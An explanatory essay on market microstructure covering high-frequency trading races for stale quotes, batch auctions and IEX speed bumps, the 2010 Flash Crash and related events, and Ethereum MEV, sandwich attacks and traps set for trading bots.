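Suppose a share is worth 10.01 dollars, and a market maker bids for 100 shares at 10.00 and offers 100 at 10.02. Public news then raises the value to 10.11. The market maker and four rivals see the news at the same moment and have equally fast computers. The market maker sends a cancellation, and each rival sends an order to buy at 10.02. The exchange processes messages one at a time, and each of the five has an equal chance of being first. The market maker cancels in time one time in five and otherwise loses 9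 dollars, so it loses 7.20 on average. Each rival gains 1.80 on average. A market maker slower than its rivals would lose the 9 dollars every time.

The market maker has to recover these losses from its other customers to stay in business. Suppose nine ordinary orders for 100 shares arrive for each piece of news. If the market maker quotes one cent from the true value, it earns $9 from these orders and keeps $1.80 after the average loss to snipers. Each rival earns the same amount by sniping. If the market maker quoted a narrower spread, it would earn more by sniping instead, and if it quoted a wider one, a rival would undercut it.

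More generally, let J be the size of the price jump, k the number of ordinary orders per jump, N the number of equally fast firms and s the distance between each quote and the true value. Market making and sniping are equally profitable when

ks − ((N − 1)/N)(J − s) = (1/N)(J − s)

which gives s = J/(k + 1). N drops out because extra rivals make the market maker lose more often but also reduce each sniper's share of the wins. The spread therefore depends on how large and frequent the jumps are. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, market makers charge a spread because some customers know more than they do. Here nobody knows more than anyone else, and investors still pay a spread of two cents.

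Faster computers do not solve the problem. A firm that buys a faster connection wins every race until its rivals buy one too. Each firm's chance then returns to one in five, the prize is still 9 dollars, and all five have paid for the connection.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, developed this argument and tested it on S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Over a few minutes, the two prices move almost together. Over a millisecond, their correlation nearly disappears because one price moves before the other. During that gap, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Over the years they studied, competition made these opportunities much shorter but hardly changed the profit on each. They estimated that this trade alone was worth about $75 million a year.

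### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Public market data do not show who lost a race, because they leave out orders that failed. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used records that included them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had required the London Stock Exchange to hand over all messages about the 350 largest British shares from a nine-week period in autumn 2015. The 2.2 billion messages included buy orders that arrived after the shares on offer had been sold and cancellations that arrived too late.

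The economists counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book. At least one had to try to trade, at least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a reaction to it. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed another 29 microseconds to respond. Two messages 100 microseconds apart were therefore probably responses to the same earlier event.

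The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two relevant ones would have come within 200 microseconds of each other only about 1.4 times a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser had reached the exchange first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average FTSE 100 share's trading day and accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares.

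Snipers won about 90% of the races, and market makers cancelled in time in the other 10%. In its first 500 microseconds, the average race attracted 3.07 attempts to trade and 0.40 attempts to cancel. If the exchange had picked the winner at random from these messages, cancellations would have won about 12% of the time, so the result fits the example of equally fast rivals. But in at least half the races nobody tried to cancel within that time, which suggests that many owners of stale quotes were too slow to compete. Six firms won 82% of races, and participants outside this group supplied 58% of the volume that snipers hit.

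The average race was worth only about £2, and about one in five showed a loss a second later. Total profits equalled 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races, which is 53 pence on a purchase of £10,000. The average effective spread, which measures the cost of trading immediately, was just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce this cost by 17%.

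Winners of these races earn an estimated £60 million a year in British shares and about $5 billion in shares worldwide. The worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It is extrapolated from one exchange in 2015 and leaves out futures, currencies and options. About a third of race volume was trading among the six leading firms, and investors bear the cost only to the extent that market makers pass it on through wider spreads.

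Few other markets allow the same test. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines trades made within microseconds of each other on the US exchange CME. Races are the leading explanation, but CME's public data do not include the failed attempts to trade that would confirm it.

Trading in dark venues does not necessarily protect investors from stale prices, because these venues often copy their prices from an exchange. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99% of dark trades at stale prices. The sums were much smaller, however. An earlier study that Aquilina co-wrote put the potential profit in British dark venues at about £4.2 million a year.

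### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges hold auctions at regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second, instead of processing orders one at a time. The exchange would collect orders without displaying them, then fill as many as possible at a single price. Orders that arrived earlier in the interval would have no advantage.

In the example, if the news arrives halfway through the interval, the market maker has 50 milliseconds to cancel its offer, far more than it needs. If the news arrives too late for it to cancel, all four rivals enter the same auction. A rival who bids 10.05 loses to one who bids 10.06, so competition pushes the price towards 10.11 and the market maker loses little. Ethereum also groups transactions into batches, but whoever assembles a batch can choose the order within it, which brings back the advantage of going first.

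*Libra* (2019), a paper on fairer ways to match orders, objects that the intervals would have to be long. If one trader's messages arrive d later than a rival's and the interval lasts L, both land in the same auction with probability (L − d)/L. If the exchange then chooses between them at random, the slower trader wins with probability

(L − d) / 2L

With a 2-millisecond interval, this is only 25% for a disadvantage of 1 millisecond, but 49.75% for the 10-microsecond gaps common in London. The objection matters for traders with much slower equipment, but not for the firms that now spend money to gain a few microseconds on each other.

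*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that very short intervals still allow some sniping, while long ones let prices go out of date, so the best length is somewhere in between.

The largest real test of frequent batch auctions came in March 2020, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced auctions about five seconds apart with continuous trading. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the quantity waiting in the order book more than doubled and that spreads narrowed. Citadel Securities is one of the largest high-frequency traders, so it has an interest in the result. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) examined the same change and found that market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders rose substantially. Other trading costs fell, but this offset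 only part of the increase. Volume also grew, probably because of sniping.

Neither study shows how auctions every tenth of a second would perform. Taiwan's auctions were about five seconds apart, so its experience is better evidence against slow auctions than against fast ones. An investor there might wait several seconds to trade, and a market maker had to leave its price exposed to whatever happened before the next auction.

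No major exchange had replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) was published. One reason is that exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, according to earlier research cited in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026). Some European exchanges run periodic auctions, but they also keep continuous order books, where snipers can still race for stale quotes.

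### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay before an order reaches the part of the exchange that matches buyers with sellers. The best-known belongs to IEX, a US exchange that delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. A market maker's cancellations pass through the same cable, so the coil alone would not protect the market maker. But IEX receives price data from other exchanges without the delay. Its software uses this data to predict when a quote is about to become stale, and can then change the price of orders whose owners have asked for this protection.

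Suppose a share's price changes on another exchange, and the news and a sniper's order both take 200 microseconds to reach IEX. IEX can adjust the quote almost immediately, but the sniper's order takes another 350 microseconds to get through the coil. Even if the sniper's link were 100 microseconds faster, the order would arrive too late.

When IEX applied to become an exchange, the SEC (2016) had to change its policy, because it had previously interpreted its rules on immediate access to quotes as banning any intentional delay. IEX then introduced exchange trading in stages, alphabetically by symbol, so researchers could compare shares that had switched with those that had not. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found that trading costs fell on average.

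A later speed bump had less encouraging results. When the exchange Amex introduced one in 2017, two measures of high-frequency trading fell by only 2.8% and 4.6%, according to *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026). The paper also cites research by Yacine Aït-Sahalia and Mehmet Sağlam, who found wider spreads and lower liquidity after the delay. A delay can have this effect if it slows market makers' quote updates as much as it slows snipers.

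An asymmetric speed bump avoids this by delaying traders who accept quotes but not market makers who change them. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) tested the idea in a laboratory market where participants could pay for faster technology. Asymmetric delays reduced their spending on speed by only 20% on average. An equal delay for all snipers does not change which one arrives first, so they still have reason to outspend each other whenever a market maker might be slow.

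### The dispute over IEX Options

In January 2025, IEX asked the SEC for permission to use its system in options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. US exchanges list about 1.5 million options, compared with about 11,000 shares and similar securities. When one share's price moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of quotes, and a sniper needs only one that is still out of date. The SEC approved the plan in September 2025.

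Citadel Securities, which handles about 30% of trading in US share options, challenged the approval in court. It called the plan a "quote-canceling scheme" that takes money from investors, according to Global Trading's *SEC approves IEX Options launch despite “Citadel’ securities campaign”* (2025). An investor might see an attractive price and send an order, but IEX could withdraw the quote while the order was in the coil. The firm's lawyer also argued that the plan unfairly favoured one group of sophisticated traders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

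A federal appeals court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Rosenbaum (2026) relied partly on statements from five options market makers that sniping was common and costly. One market maker reported spending at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to snipers, and another said it had left the business because of the cost of keeping up.

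Citadel Securities had objected that nobody had measured sniping in options as IEX had in shares. In an earlier case, IEX had shown that 24% of its share trading took place in the 0.007% of the day, less than two seconds, when its software detected an imminent price change. It had no figures for options because its options exchange had not opened. Rosenbaum replied that the law did not require such figures.

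The court also accepted that the protection would rarely affect ordinary investors. IEX estimated that it would be active for less than 0.001% of the day on average, and up to 0.2% for some options. Citadel Securities argued that ordinary orders might also cluster in these moments, because people trade options when the underlying share is moving, but it gave no evidence. The court had to decide only whether the SEC's conclusions were reasonable, so its ruling does not show that the system will lower investors' costs.

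IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, according to the clearing house OCC (2026). By then, IEX's share exchange handled more than 4% of all US share trading and about 8.5% of trading on exchanges. Most US share trading therefore still takes place without IEX's protection, even though the company has offered it for a decade.

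## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss within the next 20, though no news explained either move. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 1,000 points at its lowest. The high-frequency firms that race each other for stale quotes also bought much of what others wanted to sell, but that afternoon one mutual fund company wanted to sell far more than those firms were willing to hold.

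Staff of the futures regulator (CFTC) and the SEC published the official account in September 2010. Three later studies, all called *The Flash Crash*, test parts of it. The one by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quotes the official findings at length and examines who traded with whom. The other two examine the order book and the links between markets.

### The afternoon, minute by minute

Prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, buyers were bidding for less than half as many E-mini S&P 500 futures as they had been that morning.

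At 2:32 p.m., the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. It used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", in the words of the official report. No other trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in one day that year. When the company had made an equally large sale before, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, partly because people and price limits controlled the pace. On 6 May the algorithm sold the same number in about 20 minutes.

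At first, high-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought contracts, hoping to resell them soon, and some investors bought to keep. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought futures in Chicago and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, in New York. Their trades passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

From 2:41 to 2:44, while the program was still selling, the high-frequency traders also began to sell, unloading about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought. The E-mini fell by about 3% in four minutes. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and resold more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The official report compared this to a game of hot potato. The price dropped another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained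 in the order book, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At that moment the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. This safeguard, called Stop Logic, operates when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the price beyond a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place until a short auction set a new price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

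Many individual shares had not yet reached their lowest prices. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but orders could still go to other exchanges, where fewer buyers were waiting. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, Procter & Gamble touched $39.37 at 2:47:15 and Accenture, which had been trading near $40, sold for one cent at 2:47:54. One share of Apple sold for almost $100,000. Such prices came mostly from stub quotes, placeholder offers that market makers posted at absurd prices to meet their duty to quote, without expecting them to trade.

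Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, many of them on behalf of small investors. The exchanges later cancelled these trades but let those below the 60% threshold stand. The possibility of cancellation gave potential buyers a reason to stay out. If a trader bought Accenture shares for $1 and resold them for $30, the exchanges could cancel the purchase but let the sale stand, and the trader would then have to buy the shares back at the normal price. By 3:08, most prices were close to where they had been before the fall.

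### How trading volume produced more selling

The program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. This is usually reasonable, because heavy trading often means that many investors want to buy and sell. But when one high-frequency trader sells a contract to another, which sells it to a third, volume rises by two contracts even though nobody has agreed to hold it for more than a few seconds.

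Suppose other investors trade B contracts a minute among themselves, and intermediaries pass each contract the program sells between them h times before someone keeps it. If the program sells S contracts a minute, total volume is B + S(1 + h). A program that sells 9% of this volume settles at

S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09(1 + h))

With B = 40,000 and no passing between intermediaries, the program sells about 3,960 contracts a minute. If intermediaries pass each contract on five times, it sells about 7,830, even though no new investors have entered the market. At just over ten passes, the denominator reaches zero. Each contract sold then generates enough volume for the program to sell at least one more, and its sales grow every minute until it runs out of contracts.

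During the 14 seconds of hot-potato trading, high-frequency traders took on 200 contracts, while 9% of the volume they generated was about 2,400. The program could therefore have sold about twelve times as many contracts in response to their trading as they had absorbed.

The calculation does not show how strong the loop was in practice. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) puts the program's share at less than 9% of the volume while it was running, so it fell short of its own target. The program sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 afterward, mostly while the price was rising. Its selling was therefore enough to make the market fall only when buyers were also scarce.

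CME Group also objected to blaming the program, on the grounds that the sale was a genuine hedge for part of a $75 billion portfolio and made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day. Both points are true, but daily volume is a poor measure of what a market can absorb, for the same reason that it was a poor guide for the program's selling. A better measure is how many contracts traders were prepared to hold.

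### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues measured this with confidential records that identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading patterns. They labeled accounts as intermediaries if they bought and sold all day from 3 to 5 May without building up a large position, and kept those labels for 6 May. The 16 busiest intermediaries were classed as high-frequency traders, and the other 190 or so as market makers. They classified all other accounts separately for each of the four days. Accounts that mostly bought or mostly sold over a day were classed as fundamental buyers or sellers for that day.

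The 16 high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than about 1,500. The program was set to sell more than 13 times as much as both groups combined had held at any point in those days. While prices were falling, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, close to the number the program sold in that period. Without the program, the rest of the fundamental buying and selling might have roughly balanced, though some of those buyers may have bought only because the price had dropped.

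Most of this excess went to traders who could offset it in another market. Intermediaries could hold only a small part of it, and only briefly.

The economists then tested whether high-frequency traders had changed their behaviour. For every second, they compared changes in the group's holdings with current and recent price changes. The relationship during the fall was statistically indistinguishable from that on the three previous days, whereas the market makers' behaviour changed significantly. Some market makers did not trade at all on 6 May. The others kept what they had bought until after the pause, while the high-frequency traders sold.

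The high-frequency traders did not start the crash, but an unchanged trading rule can still make a crash worse. A program that never holds more than a few hundred contracts buys early in a fall and sells once it reaches its limit. On an ordinary afternoon, another trader soon buys those contracts. On 6 May, the program's sales added to the fund's, and the price dropped faster. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier draft by the same four economists, concluded more directly that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. The published version puts more weight on the unchanged pattern, though the two conclusions can both be right.

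The trading records list only completed trades, so they do not show how many bids each group withdrew before anyone could accept them. In a crash, these withdrawals may matter as much as the trades.

### The broken link between futures and shares

Early in the sale, arbitrageurs connected the fund company selling in Chicago with people buying shares in New York. Menkveld (2017) explains that when arbitrageurs stop trading, a large seller can sell only to buyers in the same market.

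Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, argue that this happened on 6 May. They used Waddell & Reed's own trading records and prices from both markets. They date the breakdown to about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and the repair to 2:53:33. Waddell & Reed paid heavily for selling in only one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge's account of the findings, the company sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the breakdown, and futures recovered more slowly than SPY.

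The steep fall began about three minutes before the link broke at 2:44:27, so something else must have started it. The breakdown better fits the final plunge, when bids in Chicago had almost run out, and it helps explain why the program could keep selling at poor prices while shares were already recovering. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

They also found that the program sold less aggressively than many people had assumed. Only about half of its sell orders were market orders, and the rest were limit orders. The data firm Nanex had gone further and argued that the program never took a waiting bid. The seller's records contradict that claim, but they also make it less likely that the program took waiting bids without pause.

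Arbitrageurs left these large profits untouched even though programs could see and react to both prices as the gap opened. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined every change in the futures order book and in Nasdaq's order book for SPY. It found that before the pause, SPY's book responded to price changes in Chicago after 7 or 8 milliseconds, as usual. After the pause the response disappeared, and it did not return until about 2:55.

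For roughly three minutes, SPY cost up to five index points more than the futures, and sometimes more. An E-mini contract is worth $50 per index point, so at a five-point gap, buying one contract and selling the equivalent amount of SPY would have earned $250 before costs, 20 times the smallest possible price step. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the usual arbitrageurs had reached their position limits. In a normal market, prices move both ways and let them unwind their trades. In a long one-way fall, they kept buying futures in Chicago and selling SPY in New York, and the firms that guaranteed their trades capped the position they could hold in each market. New traders with spare capital needed several minutes to arrive.

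This explanation is plausible but untested, because the data do not identify the arbitrageurs or their limits. If it is correct, the arbitrageurs stopped for the same reason as the market makers, because the sale had used up all the risk they could take on.

### Did the pause end the crash?

The futures price stopped falling almost exactly when trading resumed, which is strong evidence that the pause helped. The pause lasted five seconds, a long time for a trading program, and gave buyers a chance to enter orders before another trade moved the price. But it did not repair the market, as prices in Chicago and New York diverged most widely afterward.

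Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible cause of the recovery. Reports of SPY trades were reaching the public data feed increasingly late, so some programs may have been using outdated prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started at about the same time. Traders might have withdrawn because they distrusted the data and returned once they could tell which prices were old. Or heavy trading might have delayed the reports without the delays affecting anyone's decisions. The economists call this analysis preliminary, and the pause and the labelling came too close together for timing alone to separate their effects.

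### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in Hounslow, west London, at the request of the United States. US prosecutors and the CFTC alleged that Sarao, whom the official report had never mentioned, had helped to cause the crash by spoofing. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, reports that they put his profits over several years at $40 million.

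Sarao's false orders could stand for hours, whereas Coscia's lasted a fraction of a second. Sarao had asked a software supplier to modify a commercial trading program so that it would keep several large sell orders a few steps above the best price. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too, keeping them visible but priced too high to be filled. According to the criminal complaint, a typical set was 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh price levels, or 2,400 in all.

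According to the complaint, the program ran from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time on 6 May. Its orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini book. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. Sarao switched it off about a minute before the steep fall began. His trading that day, which included other methods, earned him about $879,000.

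After losing his fight against extradition, Sarao pleaded guilty in Chicago in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The ban on spoofing became law only after the crash, so the second count concerned later trading. He admitted gains of about $12.9 million and agreed to give them up, and a civil settlement brought the total he owed to more than $38 million. He then helped the authorities with other cases. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a London prison and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for no more prison time, citing his cooperation and his autism.

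Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he deceived other traders, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think he very probably did not. They found an unusual surplus of sell orders in the hour before the fall. It appeared from the fifth price level outward, while the first four levels were fairly balanced, which fits the government's description of his orders. But the order book had been similarly lopsided on several days in late April, when Sarao's program was also running, and no crash followed.

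They then estimated how much such orders move the price. Using 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, they compared the surplus of sell orders at each level with the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts at levels four to seven was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points, and even this was statistically significant only if the sample included 6 May itself. The market fell by about 500 basis points in the crash, some 37,000 times as much. In a second test, which followed prices for two minutes and allowed for other trading, the estimated effect was at most a few hundredths of a basis point.

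The government's expert, Terrence Hendershott, had concluded that order imbalances affect prices. Aldrich and colleagues obtained an estimate of similar size for the whole order book but found that it could easily be due to chance. They therefore disagree with Hendershott mainly about whether the effect exists, rather than how large it is.

The weakness of these tests is that they estimate the effect of false orders over seconds or minutes on an average day, whereas Sarao's orders stood for more than two hours in a market already short of buyers. If his orders persuaded some investors to withdraw their bids, there would have been fewer bids for the fund's program to sell into at 2:32. Aldrich and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out. They add that any one of millions of actions that day might have set off the crash, and that even if Sarao's did, neither he nor anyone else could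 have foreseen it.

Their own explanation, which is close to the official one, is that an anxious market and a very large sale, executed unusually fast, were enough to cause the crash. They support it with a simulation in which two high-frequency traders share a market with a third participant representing everyone else. A crash becomes more likely the more the two fast traders dominate, even if no participant receives bad news or deceives anyone. A simulation can show that these conditions are sufficient, but not that nothing else contributed.

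### Exploitation and interaction

The Flash Crash was severe mostly because of the combined effect of programs that each worked as designed. Exploitation, in the sense of profiting from another program's predictable reaction at its owner's expense, played a smaller part. The fund's program sold in response to trading volume, regardless of who had produced it. High-frequency traders passed contracts to each other to get rid of them. The arbitrageurs who stopped trading hurt the fund by doing so.

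The fund's program sold more when volume rose, so a trader who recognised it could have exploited it by selling futures short, trading back and forth to raise the volume, and buying them back at a lower price. The official investigation attributed the hot-potato trading to 16 firms limiting their own positions, which would have produced the same pattern as such a plan.

Sarao's false orders were exploitation, since he profited when other traders mistook them for real supply. Some of the high-frequency trading was also exploitation, in a milder sense. From 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders made 34% of all purchases that accepted a waiting offer, but 58% of such purchases in the last 100 contracts before the best ask rose. They seem to have taken stale offers just before slower traders could withdraw them. Kirilenko and colleagues found much the same pattern on 6 May. This trading may have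 made slower traders more reluctant to quote, but it had also occurred on the previous three days without a crash.

### The Treasury market in 2014 and Citigroup's mistake in 2022

Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury notes, which falls when their price rises, dropped 16 basis points and rebounded. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no new information explained the swing. Five US authorities, including the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, investigated and reported in July 2015 that they had found no single cause. High-speed trading firms did more than half the trading. They stayed in the market but offered smaller quantities, while banks widened their spreads and sometimes stopped quoting.

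Waiting orders were scarce, as in 2010, but investigators found no single huge order like Waddell & Reed's that could account for the move. A market can therefore lurch and recover when many programs adjust to each other, even without one very large customer. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal" in automated markets.

The cause of the flash crash on 2 May 2022, by contrast, was plain. A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed the figure into the field for the number of units, creating a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, and the other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm that was supposed to sell it in pieces over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order, after about 15 minutes. Fewer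 people than usual were trading because of a public holiday in London, and Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%.

British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 for its weak controls. The trader had received 711 warnings on one screen, but could see only the first 18 without scrolling and could dismiss them all at once. Nobody had manipulated the market or exploited the algorithm. As in 2010, an execution program correctly carried out a harmful instruction, but the size of Citigroup's order was a mistake, whereas Waddell & Reed intended to sell 75,000 contracts.

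Automatic selling also triggered more automatic selling in the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025, when Hyperliquid forcibly closed many traders' positions. That crash began with real news, a threat of new US tariffs on Chinese goods, and a chain of liquidations deepened it. A borrower whose collateral has run out cannot stop a liquidation, whereas Waddell & Reed could have stopped its program at any time.

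## Ethereum trading bots and the traps set for them

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. It also runs programs, including automated exchanges where people swap digital tokens. Traders on Ethereum can often read each other's orders before the orders execute, whereas traders in stock and futures markets usually have to guess which orders others will send next. Bots search the queue of pending transactions for trades they can exploit, and since at least 2021 other programmers have exploited those bots with trades that only looked profitable.

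### How orders become visible

To trade, a user signs a transaction and sends it to one of Ethereum's computers, which passes it on to the others. The transaction then waits in a public pool, the mempool, until someone puts it in a block, a batch of entries added to the ledger. Anyone watching the mempool can see which tokens the user wants to swap, how many, and the worst price the user will accept.

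Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. The network randomly picks a validator for each block from the people who have deposited ETH, Ethereum's currency. The validator may choose the block's transactions and their order, but most validators leave this to specialists through MEV-Boost, open-source software that the research organisation Flashbots introduced in 2022.

Bot owners send bundles of transactions to specialists called builders. The transactions in each bundle must run together and in a fixed order. Each builder assembles a complete block and offers the validator a payment for using it. An intermediary called a relay shows the validator the payment and the block's header, a short summary that does not reveal the transactions. The relay hands over the transactions only after the validator has committed to the block by signing the header. Otherwise, the validator could copy the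 bots' trades or rearrange them.

Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available to whoever can choose, add or reorder the transactions in a block. Torpey (2026) explains in *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* that the advantage comes from seeing other people's transactions before they are final. A bot owner who doesn't assemble blocks can get the same advantage by paying a block builder for a particular place in the order.

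### A sandwich attack

Many automated exchanges have no order book. They hold a pool of two tokens and set the price with a formula. If the pool contains x ETH and y USDC (a token worth one dollar), every trade has to leave the product x × y unchanged, ignoring fees. A buyer who pays v USDC therefore receives

xv / (y + v)

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, so a very small purchase costs 2,000 USDC per ETH. A buyer who spends 100,000 USDC gets 47.62 ETH, at an average price of 2,100 USDC per ETH.

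A bot sees this purchase in the mempool and places one transaction before it and another after it, which traders call a sandwich attack:

| Trade | Trader receives | ETH in pool | USDC in pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot spends 50,000 USDC | 24.39 ETH | 975.61 | 2,050,000 |
| Victim spends 100,000 USDC | 45.38 ETH | 930.23 | 2,150,000 |
| Bot sells 24.39 ETH | 54,932 USDC | 954.62 | 2,095,068 |

The bot makes about 4,930 USDC, and the victim gets 2.24 ETH less than without the attack. The missing ETH stays in the pool, and the bot's profit comes out of the pool's USDC. A typical pool fee of 0.3% per trade would cost the bot a little over 300 USDC, and it also has to pay the builder.

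The victim can limit the damage by setting a strict minimum on the amount of ETH they will accept. If the minimum is 1% below the expected 47.62 ETH, the bot can spend only about 10,320 USDC beforehand, and its profit drops to about 1,050 USDC. But a strict minimum also makes the purchase more likely to fail when the price moves for other reasons.

A sandwich attack is a form of order anticipation that involves much less guesswork than in the stock market. The bot can read the size of the victim's order and calculate its own profit to the cent. If the builder keeps the bundle together, the bot doesn't buy unless the victim does.

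### The growth of MEV and the move to private channels

Philip Daian and seven co-authors introduced the term MEV, then short for "miner extractable value", in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). Miners, who assembled Ethereum's blocks until validators replaced them in September 2022, usually put the transactions with the highest fees first. Daian and colleagues recorded bots repeatedly raising their fees to get ahead of rivals that had found the same opportunity. They warned that the profits from reordering transactions could become large enough to tempt miners to rewrite recent blocks, which would make the ledger less reliable.

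Kaihua Qin, Liyi Zhou and Arthur Gervais, in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (2021), estimated that traders had extracted about $541 million in 32 months. Sandwich attacks accounted for $174 million of this, and the rest came from liquidating borrowers and from price differences between exchanges. In figures published by Cointelegraph in December 2025, the analytics firm EigenPhi estimated that bots took nearly $10 million a month from sandwich attacks alone in late 2024 and about $2.5 million in October 2025, even though trading on automated exchanges had grown.

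Private channels probably explain part of this fall. A wallet can send a transaction directly to builders instead of broadcasting it, so bots watching the mempool never see it. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found that about 40% of sandwich victims, and 54% of repeat victims, began using private channels within 60 days.

A private channel protects users only if everyone who handles the transaction keeps it secret and does not tamper with its place in the block. The same study confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on private transactions in November and December 2024. They cost the victims about $409,000, far less than bots were taking from public transactions at the time.

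Hiding users' orders in private channels does not prevent arbitrage between pools and conventional exchanges, because the arbitrageur needs only the two prices. This arbitrage resembles the race for stale quotes. A pool's price changes only when someone trades with the pool, so if ETH rises on a large conventional exchange, the pool keeps selling it at the old price until an arbitrageur buys. Fei Wu and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 19 large trading operations had extracted $234 million this way between August 2023 and March 2025.

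### Tokens that cheat the buyer

A sandwich bot has seconds to decide whether to buy a token it may never have traded. Anyone can create a token on Ethereum and write the program that governs its transfers. In 2021 the programmer Nathan Worsley published Salmonella, a token designed to exploit bots that did not check how it worked.

Salmonella behaved normally when its owner traded it. When anyone else did, it delivered only 10% of the tokens due but recorded a transfer of the full amount. The owner set up a pool of Salmonella and ETH, then sent a large purchase through the mempool with a very low minimum on the number of tokens it would accept. This made the purchase look like an easy target for a sandwich bot. The bot bought first, received a tenth of the tokens it had paid for and could not sell enough to recover its ETH. That ETH stayed in the pool, where the owner could withdraw it.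 Worsley reported taking about 100 ETH from bots this way.

The bots had relied on tokens' transfer records, which are quick to check and are accurate for well-known tokens. A more careful bot simulates its purchase and sale beforehand and counts the tokens it would hold after each step, which exposes Salmonella. This check is less reliable against a token that can detect a simulation and behave normally until the real trade.

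Salmonella harmed few people other than bot operators, because hardly anyone else had a reason to buy an unknown token seconds before a stranger did. The purchase the bots targeted was bait placed by the token's owner. The owner induced the bots to trade, as Coscia did with spoofing, except that these bots were trying to exploit the order they saw.

### The April 2023 operation

The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used real tokens and changed the order of the trades instead. According to the IRS's *Two brothers arrested for attacking the Ethereum blockchain* (2024), they planned for months and studied how their intended victims traded. In April 2023 they took about $25 million from three traders' bots in roughly 12 seconds.

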